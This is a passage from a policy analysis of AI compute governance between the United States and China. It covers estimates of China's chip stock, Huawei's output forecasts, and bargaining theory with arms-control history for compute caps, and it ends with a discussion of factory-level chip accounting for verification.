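A limit on chip numbers needs a starting count for each country. Published estimates for China at the end of 2025 run from a little over one million H100e to nearly five million, out of a world total of about twenty million. The estimates differ partly because some analysts count the chips that Chinese companies own, some count the chips inside China, and some count the chips anywhere in the world that Chinese companies can use.

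### What China had at the end of 2025

China's share of AI computing power is lowest when measured by ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, while Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI divided the main suppliers' chip sales among buyers, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. For China it counted only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought legally, so the figure excludes smuggled chips, compute rented abroad, and chips from Cambricon, Alibaba and other smaller Chinese designers.

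Counting by location roughly doubles China's share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and production data, finds that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The 10% probably includes some smuggled chips, because Chinese customs officers can record a server from Malaysia whether or not American law allowed the sale. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

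Smuggling explains most of the difference between 5% and 10%. The estimate Feith gave the Senate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimated the same flow of chips twice, first as they left legal channels and then as dealers sold them in China. For the first estimate, it added up the public allegations of diversion, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, made up about nine-tenths of that. The paper then assumed that prosecutors and journalists had found about a quarter of all diversion, and arrived at a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave a final median of 660,000.

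The detection rate matters most in this calculation, and Epoch AI could only guess that it was between 10% and 80%. Most of the allegations are also unproven. American prosecutors accuse the Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China in the indictment. An earlier estimate for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was similar, with a median of 140,000 chips (CNAS, 2025) against 169,000 in Epoch AI's model. The two estimates are not fully independent, though, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

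Rented compute is even harder to estimate. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put it at about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million. The estimate starts with known clusters, above all one that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and scales up to account for unreported ones. When asked, none of the four big American cloud providers would say how much of their compute serves Chinese companies.

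King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound, about 670,000 H100e, is the sum of the reported deals. The upper bound, about nine million, is the world's stock minus everything that is not for rent or that American AI developers have reserved. King thinks the true figure is much closer to the lower bound. In one known deal, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s, according to Carnegie Endowment researchers. Those chips amount to less than 40,000 H100e.

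ChinaTalk added four categories together:

| Source of China's compute, end of 2025 | Median, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million |
| All four | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

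The total is about 14% of the world's stock. A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also reached 2.8 million. That writer conceded that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

The first three categories, which are the ones inside China, total 1.8 million H100e. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article links to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration and quotes it as putting the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million PFLOPS (1.59 × 10^21 FLOP per second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials measured at 16-bit precision, or half as many if they measured at 8-bit. The 16-bit figure is surprisingly close to the outside estimate, but a single national total doesn't show which chips it includes.

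### What Huawei can make

Analysts forecasting future output focus on Huawei, which accounts for over three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. Epoch AI estimates how many Ascend chips Huawei can finish with the memory it can obtain, then multiplies that number by each chip's rated computing power. It expects 1.5 million chips in 2026, nearly twice the 800,000 in 2025. Half of the 2026 chips would use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories already make in quantity. Another 510,000 would depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 would use Chinese HBM.

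Those 1.5 million chips amount to 0.88 million H100e. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% if every uncertainty is resolved in Huawei's favour. McGuire's December 2025 analysis also estimated 4% for 2026, but assumed two million Huawei chips.

| Year and assumption | Huawei's output, H100e | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
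| 2026, all memory sources | 0.88 million | Under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

Huawei's share falls from 4% to 1% partly because the 2028 figure leaves out chips that use foreign HBM or slower memory, which together make up most of this year's output. Chinese HBM could support only about 0.12 million H100e in 2026, so Huawei's output of chips using it would grow about eightfold in two years. Huawei's share would still be tiny because Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to quadruple over the same period, to nearly 100 million H100e.

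The forecast for Nvidia therefore matters as much as the one for Huawei. If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2026 level, Huawei's optimistic 2030 total would be between half and three-quarters of Nvidia's. The smuggling case in the table shows how large the gap is, but Epoch AI considers that case implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

The optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese memory makers devote eighteen times as much capacity to HBM as they did at the end of 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier. If that memory turns out to be foreign, even Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips made with Chinese HBM this year is too high.

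Huawei's chip designs are advancing faster than its supply. In September it scheduled the Ascend 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, but that Huawei admitted supply cannot keep up with demand. Epoch AI updated its forecast a week later but kept the same headline figures, which makes sense if memory limits output, since a better chip design does not increase the memory supply.

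Some forecasts of Chinese output are far higher. TrendForce's forecast of five million high-end chips for 2026 is hard to reconcile with IDC's count of at most 1.3 million shipped by Chinese suppliers in the first half of the year. They would have to ship nearly three times as many in the second half. Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million for Huawei is much more plausible, though Huawei would still have to ship about 60% more in the second half than the 572,000 IDC counted in the first.

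The investment firm Bernstein expects China's capacity to make AI chips to exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to the trade site Forkast. If China accounts for a fifth or more of world demand, as Dadao Times estimates, output worth a few per cent of Nvidia's could not meet Chinese demand. Bernstein may be counting chips without weighting them by computing power, or may expect Chinese buyers to settle for much less than they want.

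### Imports could change the balance faster

Washington could add to China's compute much faster than Huawei can. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records showing that Chinese companies had asked to buy 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, they would add 0.88 million H100e, as much as Huawei's whole output for the year. But each entry is labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

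More powerful chips would have a larger effect. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, analysed a proposal to sell China the B30A, a Blackwell-generation chip more than twelve times as powerful as the H20. That makes one B30A worth about 1.8 H100e, so a million of them would equal all the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025. The think tank concluded that Chinese developers would have supercomputers as powerful as American developers have, at a similar cost. It also expected American customers to get fewer chips if Nvidia's production was already at full capacity.

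### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have underestimated how many chips Huawei could ship. In July 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 Ascends that year and might make fewer. McGuire doubled the highest public estimate to get a very aggressive assumption of 800,000 for 2025, which is now Epoch AI's central estimate.

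SemiAnalysis did better, with a forecast of 805,000. It also gave a much lower figure based on the memory shortage, and the two are compatible only if the lower one leaves out foreign memory already in storage. Imported parts probably explain much of the underestimate. Investigators who took apart an Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Estimates based on what Chinese factories could make would have missed those chips.

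Predictions about chip quality were more accurate. Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese hardware to stay at least a generation behind. At the time, Nvidia's leading chip had about three times the computing power of Huawei's. Epoch AI now estimates that it has nearly seven times as much, though it compares the chips at a lower numerical precision.

At least one forecast from the first half of 2026 had legally imported H200s supplying about 60% of the compute that China would acquire this year, and Huawei only about a quarter. But Beijing turned away nearly all of the H200s. The forecaster could not have known that from factory data, and the error was larger than any of the mistakes about Huawei's output.

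The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave China 15% of the world's compute in its AI 2027 scenario. The group's *Why America Wins* explains that China would then put 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American company had 15% to 20%. ChinaTalk's estimate of 14% is close, but only because it includes a million H100e that Chinese companies rent. Beijing could not easily move those chips into a national project, because they are in other countries and belong to other companies.

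### The argument that a window is closing

Ansari thinks time is short for regulating AI through hardware. The functions a treaty would most need, such as meters that count a chip's operations, do not yet exist in usable form. Ansari adopts an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them. It would then take another four years for enough of the chips in use to have them. If the firms started today, both steps would be complete between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects chipmaking to stay concentrated for roughly that long, so if the firms start late, a few governments could no longer be able to require the technology by the time it is ready.

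The four-year estimate for deployment may be too pessimistic. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the chips sold in any one year would make up 60% of all the compute sold up to the end of that year, and two years' sales would make up 84%. A meter in every new chip would therefore cover most of the world's compute within two years. Older chips would still matter, because the 2025 stock could do a great deal of training, but they would make up a shrinking share of the total.

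Washington can require a meter in Nvidia's chips but has never been able to require one in Huawei's. But Chinese chipmaking is also concentrated: Huawei designs most of the compute and SMIC makes most of the processors. Beijing could impose a standard on those two firms more easily than Washington could persuade its allies to impose one on theirs. If Beijing were willing, it could do this for as long as Chinese chipmaking depends on a few companies, whatever happens to the West's share of the market.

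### What Washington can still withhold

Some American leverage will last longer than the rest. Finished chips are already much less useful for bargaining because Beijing refuses them. Rented compute is still useful because it makes up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total and the November rule gave Washington some control over it. The Carnegie Endowment found that much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese companies on five- to seven-year contracts. Refusing licences would therefore disrupt plans that run into the 2030s.

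The timetable for memory is clearer. Huawei should use up its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) this year, while Chinese HBM production is only starting. In 2027 foreign memory would be worth more to Huawei than at any time since the controls began. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to narrow from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028, and after that weaker processors will hold Huawei back more than a shortage of memory. An offer to relax the controls on HBM would therefore be most valuable in the next year or two.

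Leverage over chipmaking tools should last longest. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese companies to make advanced lithography machines before 2030, which would leave SMIC at least one generation behind until the end of the decade. The Institute for Progress, like McGuire, sees this as a reason to tighten the controls on tools, because Chinese factories cannot make AI chips at scale without foreign tools. Anthropic argues that the United States can still lock in a lead by 2028 if it closes the loopholes now. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips it wants to restrict, but its view that the controls constrain them is consistent with Epoch AI's figures.

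### Counting China's chips before there are many more

Counting all of China's chips would be difficult now, and the evidence suggests that it will become easier in one way and harder in another. Much of the present uncertainty comes from smuggled chips, but these are aging, and newer chips will soon outnumber them.

If Huawei adds about a million H100e in each of 2027 and 2028, China will have about 4.7 million at the end of 2028, before any imports or chips from other Chinese makers. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would make two and a half to four times that total in 2030 alone. If output grew steadily in between, chips made in 2029 and 2030 would make up about four-fifths of China's compute at the end of 2030. An agreement that began counting new chips in 2029 would therefore miss only about a fifth of the 2030 stock, even if nobody ever established how many H100s smugglers had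 brought in.

But missing chips can still wreck an agreement politically. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, and international inspectors found signs that it had separated more. The disputed amount was enough for at most one or two bombs. North Korea refused further inspections and in 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An error of several hundred thousand H100e in China's first declaration would matter less militarily than a bomb. But the two governments would have no shared evidence to settle the dispute, and American opponents of a deal could call the error proof of cheating.

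Counting chips also gets harder as more companies join the industry. In 2025 Huawei, SMIC and a single leading memory maker accounted for most of China's production. Epoch AI expects several other memory makers to reach meaningful HBM capacity by 2030, and Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba are making more of their own chips. Inspectors could watch a handful of sites in 2027 but might need to watch dozens by 2030, each with its own trade secrets to protect. This seems to be the only way in which time is running out, and it is happening slowly.

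### The case for waiting

Someone who trusts Epoch AI's figures could conclude that Washington need not hurry. Huawei would match Nvidia this year only if the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 25, and past errors about Huawei's production were about a factor of two. A limit on chip numbers signed now would mostly constrain the United States. If both countries froze production at the 2026 level, Nvidia would give up the growth to nearly 100 million H100e that Epoch AI expects in 2028, while Huawei would give up almost nothing.

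The same arithmetic implies that Washington would gain more from limits later. An American president might make concessions to restrain a Chinese industry that makes 12 to 18 million H100e a year. Moscow and Washington signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had more of them than the United States. Beijing also has a reason to wait, because a limit agreed in 2030 would leave it with far more compute than one agreed today. If both governments reason this way, time is not running out, because the period in which they want an agreement has not started.

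China's small share of the world's compute is less reassuring to people who worry about highly capable AI regardless of who builds it. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At a third of its rated speed, Horinger could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. By early 2028, when Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 H100e, the same run would take less than four weeks. Because the compute needed to reach a given ability falls every year, a site like this may be enough to train a dangerous model long before China has a tenth of the world's compute.

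Governments could also start developing the means of checking an agreement before they are ready to sign one. On Ansari's timetable, if they waited until 2030 to seek metered chips, once China's output had made limits attractive, they would have them between 2035 and 2038. Starting the engineering now would bring that forward by about four years, and neither country would have to accept a limit on its compute to begin.

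## Why a trailing power resists caps, and which caps it might accept

If the United States and China agreed now to add no more AI chips, the United States would keep about seven times as much compute as China, according to Epoch AI's count of where AI compute has ended up since 2022. China could not narrow that ratio without breaking the agreement. Because of this freezing problem, a government that expects its own industry to catch up would want something of similar value in return for giving up the chance to do so.

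Whether a freeze helps the trailing country depends on how the gap would change without one. If the gap would widen, a freeze helps, because the leader has to stop too. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia by 2028. If officials in both countries believed this, the Chinese should want a freeze and the Americans should refuse one. Outsiders do not know which forecast Beijing works from, but it probably expects its own chipmakers to do better, since it turned away Nvidia's H200s.

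### Bargaining while power shifts

Political scientists developed a theory of bargaining between rivals of changing strength in order to explain wars. Fighting is costly, so two governments that could foresee the result would both do better to agree on it and skip the war. James Fearon argued that they may still fail, because a rising state cannot bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduced this to a general condition. Let d be the share of the disputed prize that a war would destroy, and Δ the amount by which the rising state's chance of winning will go up. A declining state that cares enough about the future will fight now if

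Δ × (1 − d) > d

The declining state attacks if it would lose more by waiting than the two states would save by not fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, the declining state attacks once it expects the other's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

A country that leads in AI has milder options than war, such as tighter export controls or a ban on servicing chipmaking machines. A trailing country that fears these measures has a reason to limit its own growth. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) showed that in a model where rivals can trade away the sources of their power, shifting power never leads to war. One of its examples is Choiseul, the French foreign minister who in the eighteenth century kept his rebuilt navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack.

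Chadefaux also showed that such bargains can fail when the same asset produces both power and wealth. He wrote that China might not be willing to slow its economy simply to reassure its neighbours. This is a serious problem for caps on compute, because a country that gives up AI chips loses power and also much of what its companies could have done with them, whereas one that gives up a battleship loses little except naval strength.

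Fearon later showed that rivals can still avoid fighting when each concession makes the other side stronger, as long as they concede a little at a time and small concessions cause only small changes in power. Bargaining can break down over something like a mountain pass, which transforms the military balance as soon as one side holds it. If governments think AI has a similar threshold, where a slightly better model gives its owner a decisive advantage, they will be wary of even small increases in a rival's chips.

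### What earlier trailing powers did

In 1922 Japan accepted a lower limit on capital ships than the United States and Britain. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the Washington conference by proposing that the naval powers stop building battleships, scrap certain named ships and keep to a fixed ratio. The resulting treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, which was 60% of the American tonnage rather than the 70% Japan had requested.

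In return the United States scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones, by Chadefaux's count, and agreed with Britain not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, saw that a smaller American fleet would threaten Japan less, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Each government also had reason to doubt that it would win an arms race. Japanese moderates feared what one would do to the economy. Congress would probably never have paid for the whole fleet the US Navy had planned, and without a treaty Japan might well have built beyond three-fifths of American strength.

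That changed in the 1930s. In October 1934 Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same total tonnage for every power, according to the World War II Multimedia Database. In December it gave two years' notice that it was leaving the treaty. The United States and Britain refused equality at a conference in London, and Japan walked out in January 1936. In a newspaper report of the time, *Naval Policy*, a Japanese spokesman insisted that Japan did not mean to build up to the level of the other two. But the encyclopedia entry *London Naval Treaties* dates the planning of Japan's Yamato battleships, which were nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed, to 1934.

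In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. The United States, which had about nine bombs, would give them up only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have ended its bomb programme and opened its territory to inspectors while the Americans still held their weapons. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted existing bombs destroyed first, within three months of a ban. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

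The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 treats its members unequally. It recognises as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a device before 1967, and every other member promises never to acquire one. In return, those members received access to civilian nuclear technology, some assurance that their neighbours would also abstain, and a promise, with no deadline, that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the yearly assessment by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Most members have nevertheless kept the bargain for over half a century. India, which missed the cut-off, never signed.

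China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, which put it in the treaty's privileged group of nuclear-weapon states, but it denounced the treaty as discriminatory and joined only in 1992. It now defends the treaty as the "cornerstone" of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, as Xinhua's *NPT remains cornerstone of international non-proliferation and nuclear disarmament regime* (2026) reported after the failed conference.

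China refuses to join nuclear limits that would place it in a lower tier. SIPRI estimates that it has about 620 warheads, against roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, a gap about as large as its gap in compute. On 5 February 2026, the day the last American–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons expired, a spokesman said that China would not take part in disarmament talks "for the time-being" because its forces were "by no means at the same level" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 5, 2026*, 2026). In October another spokesperson, quoted by 凤凰网, called the demand that China join unfair, unreasonable and impossible at this stage.

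Beijing has at times said what would make it consider nuclear limits. According to Alexander Savelyev of the Primakov Institute in Moscow, it promised to consider talks once the United States and Russia had cut their arsenals to roughly its own level. Trump described a less demanding condition on 19 November, when he, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks but not to any limits. He told Fox News that China would stop building nuclear weapons if the United States cut 2,000 of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That would still leave the United States with about three times as many warheads as China has now. China has not confirmed the offer, though Xi did leave out the usual demand for deep American cuts before any talks.

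China's refusal has left it free to build, and it is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. SIPRI reports that American advocates of a larger U.S. arsenal cite China's new deployments to support their case.

### Four caps compared

Different caps affect a trailing country very differently. This example starts the leader's stock of chips at 72 and the follower's at 10, using the percentages in Epoch AI's count as index numbers. In a catch-up race, the follower's stock doubles every year and the leader's grows by half. In a runaway race, the rates are reversed. After three years without an agreement, the leader would have 243 to the follower's 80 in the catch-up race, and 576 to 34 in the runaway race.

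The table compares a freeze at present levels, an equal ceiling of 30 units of compute, a common ceiling that starts at 80 and rises by 10 a year, and a cap that limits any single training run to 6 units for three months. Each country is assumed to put a quarter of its chips into its largest run, so the leader's run starts at 18 units and the follower's at 2.5.

| Cap | When it binds the leader | When it binds the follower (catch-up / runaway) | Leader's stock as a multiple of the follower's after three years (catch-up / runaway) |
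|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never | 3 / 17 |
| Freeze at 72 and 10 | At once | At once | 7.2 / 7.2 |
| Equal ceiling of 30 | At once, and it must give up 42 | 19 months / 33 months | 1 / 1 |
| Ceiling of 80, rising by 10 a year | Within five months | 3½ years / 6½ years | 1.4 / 3.3 |
| Runs of at most 6 units | At once, and its largest run shrinks by two-thirds | 15 months / 26 months | 3 / 17 |

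A freeze favours the leader if the follower is catching up, and the follower if the leader is pulling away. If both governments expect the same trend, one of them will object unless it gains something else, such as greater safety. Both would welcome a freeze only if each feared losing the race, as was nearly the case in 1922. Today McGuire and others in Washington expect the gap to widen, while Beijing seems to expect it to narrow.

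The equal ceiling is the "common upper limit" that Japan wanted. Under it, the leader would have to scrap or seal more than half of its chips, while the follower kept building for another year and a half or more.

Under the rising ceiling, neither side scraps anything, and in both races the follower does better than it would without a deal. The schedule also sets how fast power can shift, which the rising state in Powell's model cannot otherwise promise. But the ceiling would constrain the leader for years before it constrained the follower. The follower could close most of the gap and leave just as the ceiling began to constrain it, so the leader would want penalties for leaving that grew as the gap closed.

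A cap on training runs binds the leader first only if it falls between the two countries' largest runs. The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would bind both countries, since Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^26 FLOP might hardly bind anyone, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less. A well-placed cap would equalise the largest runs, but the leader could still do twelve such runs at once and the follower only one.

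How much those extra runs are worth is in dispute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) checked what share of a catalogue of past innovations researchers could have developed under various compute caps, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If so, a follower with few chips could find many of the same methods as the leader. But if Kaplan is right about how much AI research depends on compute, the leader would stay ahead.

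### What Chinese-made chips change

Chinese-made chips improve what Beijing can expect without an agreement. If a follower had no chip industry and faced a complete embargo, its stock of 10 could not grow and would shrink as chips wore out. Almost any deal that let it buy enough chips to reach 30 would be an improvement. A follower that can increase its stock by half every year reaches 34 in three years by itself. At that point a ceiling of 30 would leave it with less than it could build alone, so it would demand more in return for signing.

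A domestic chip industry gives Beijing something to negotiate with, because Washington cannot limit Huawei's chips by refusing export licences. Similarly, in 1946 the Soviet Union could offer only a promise not to build a bomb, but by 1972 it had a large missile force to bargain with.

These two effects probably do not occur at the same time. Beijing can demand more in return for accepting a cap as soon as it expects its chipmakers to succeed, while Washington will value Chinese restraint only once China has substantial output to restrain. Huawei's output is still small, so conditions for an agreement are now close to their worst. They could improve if Chinese output grows quickly, because Beijing's demands already reflect the expected growth and may not rise much further.

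### Why the leader will not pay for parity

The leader also has reason to resist caps, because any cap that a trailing country finds attractive gives away part of an advantage that the leader expects to keep. American politicians of both parties have promised to preserve that advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites President Biden's farewell warning that "America — not China — must lead the world" in AI, and Senator Ted Cruz's remark that "America has to beat China in the AI race". A president who signed an equal cap would have to explain why American companies were sealing their data centres while Chinese companies built new ones.

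Parity in compute would also leave the leader less time to respond to cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a pause agreed by a leader and a follower six months behind. If the follower cheats, it takes twelve months to catch up, because it initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from copying the leader and so slows down as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

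Response time also shrinks in Gan's model because both countries' chip stocks keep growing during the pause. The follower's catch-up time falls from twelve months to under six after two years, and the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving monitoring costs extends this period to nearly 32 months. Gan compares this with Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the two countries to pause their most advanced AI from 2035 to 2040. Under the model's assumptions, a pause that long would need cheaper monitoring, joint safety research or some limit on chips. A cap on training runs alone would not stop the chip stocks from growing.

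A leading power might accept an unequal burden to avoid something worse. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which China threatens nuclear war over an American system that can do almost all remote work, and the two sides agree that China may verify a slowdown in the United States. Most of the monitoring falls on the United States, which has about 80% of the world's chips, and China might also receive older models or a share of the economic gains. This agreement is attractive to the trailing side, but it takes such a threat to obtain.

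Washington would give up less under a cap between a freeze and parity than under parity itself. If the leader stayed at 72 and the follower could grow to three-fifths of that, as Japan's fleet could, the follower's limit would be 43, more than four times its present stock. It would reach that limit in about two years in the catch-up race and three and a half in the runaway race. Washington would keep a much smaller lead than it has now, and Beijing would have to accept permanent second place. Japan accepted those terms when it was already much closer to its rivals, and gave notice that it would withdraw less than thirteen years later.

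## Counting chips at the factory: processors, memory and packages

Three of the four caps compared above limit a country's stock of chips, so each government would need to know how many chips the other was adding. Upstream verification means counting chips at the factories that make the processors, memory and packages, before anyone installs them in a data centre.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for the buildings that house them. They think a government could hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which needs about six megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. But in 2024, when they were writing, fewer than 20 factories made the world's leading AI processors.

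*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how each part of a verification system would cope as the amount of compute that matters shrinks. Hidden clusters become harder to find as that amount falls, but tracking new chips works much the same at any scale because inspectors follow each chip individually. If tracking succeeds, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Smaller limits would eventually make secret chip factories practical, but a secret factory would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied. This argument relies on the dominance of TSMC, ASML and three foreign memory makers, so for Chinese chips it has to hold for a different set of factories.

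### Balancing the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material by accountancy. The operator of a plant keeps a ledger, its government reports the figures to the agency, and inspectors compare samples of them with the material itself. For any period,

unexplained amount = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of plutonium is rarely zero, because plutonium sticks to pipes and instruments are imprecise. Inspectors look for a gap too large for such errors to explain. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3% of what its Tokai reprocessing plant had handled in 25 years, was unaccounted for. That was enough for about 25 bombs, using the IAEA's working figure of eight kilograms each. Officials mainly blamed waste and poor estimates, and nobody showed that any of the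 plutonium had been stolen.

Chips should be easier to account for than nuclear material because they are separate items that factories already count. Each wafer has a fixed number of dies, and machines test every die and classify it as good or scrap. Ansari describes a registry that would track each advanced AI chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to nuclear accountancy.

The packaging plant is where the ledgers meet. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for example, combines two processor dies with four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its smaller version. This is one month at an imaginary plant that starts 100,000 packages and finds that a fifth of them fail:

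| | Processor dies | Memory stacks |
|---|---|---|
| In store at the start | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| Received | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Shipped in 80,000 working packages | 160,000 | 320,000 |
| Destroyed in 20,000 failed packages | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| In store at the end | 38,000 | 88,000 |
| Unexplained | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The missing dies would make 1,000 chips, but the missing memory stacks would make only 500. So at most 500 complete chips could have left the plant unrecorded, unless it had memory from elsewhere. Each ledger can be used to check the other because different companies make the dies and the memory.

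Failed packages are the weak point in the count, because a plant could report working ones as failures. If one in twenty of those 20,000 reported failures worked, the plant would have 1,000 undeclared chips a month and its records would still balance. The MIRI draft treaty treats a broken chip as a working one until the treaty's technical body has certified that the chip was destroyed. Inspectors would also want to retest some of the failures themselves.

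The same records would help monitors enforce a cap on production. Under the draft, the council could limit each year's output to enough chips to replace old ones and allow modest growth.

Such a ledger would reveal each factory's yield, the share of its output that works, which chipmakers guard closely. American officials could use CXMT's yields to decide which tools to restrict next, and Chinese officials could learn a good deal about Micron's yields. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar objection in 2004, when Brazil screened off the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design. The IAEA agreed to an arrangement that left them largely hidden. Under a chip agreement, inspectors could likewise count only finished goods and supervised scrap at the factory gate, though this would leave more room for error.

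### What each check would show

Resident inspectors would learn the most, because they could see which chips were on the wafers, how many passed testing and whether staff destroyed the scrap. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests they could also sample chips, perhaps partway through production, to check for any built-in controls the agreement required. Scher and Thiergart think inspections of chip factories, with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, could be ready in under a year if governments agreed to them.

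Cameras and seals would show whether anyone had moved wafers or opened a storage area between visits, but not which dies were defective. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Toolmakers' service records would show how many machines a plant had and roughly how heavily it used them, but usually not which chips it was making.

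Power use would be the crudest of these checks, because a chip factory's ventilation and cooling run day and night whether it is making phone processors or AI chips. Electricity readings and satellite images are better evidence that a plant has closed than of which chips it makes, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes using them to check for closures.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes checks for several ways a country could undercount its chips. Counters on declared machines or their power supply could reveal that the machines made more than the owner reported. Inspectors could look for undeclared machines by comparing the building with its plans, and for unreported output by monitoring purchases of materials and shipments through the gate.

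Gate checks would be harder than they were at the missile factories because wafers are much smaller than missiles. About 80 dies the size of those in Huawei's older Ascend 910C fit on one wafer, and one person can carry a box of 25 wafers. Each 910C uses two dies, so that box could hold enough dies for up to 1,000 chips. Inspectors would need to track wafers inside the factory as well as check lorries at the gate.

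### The Chinese factories that matter

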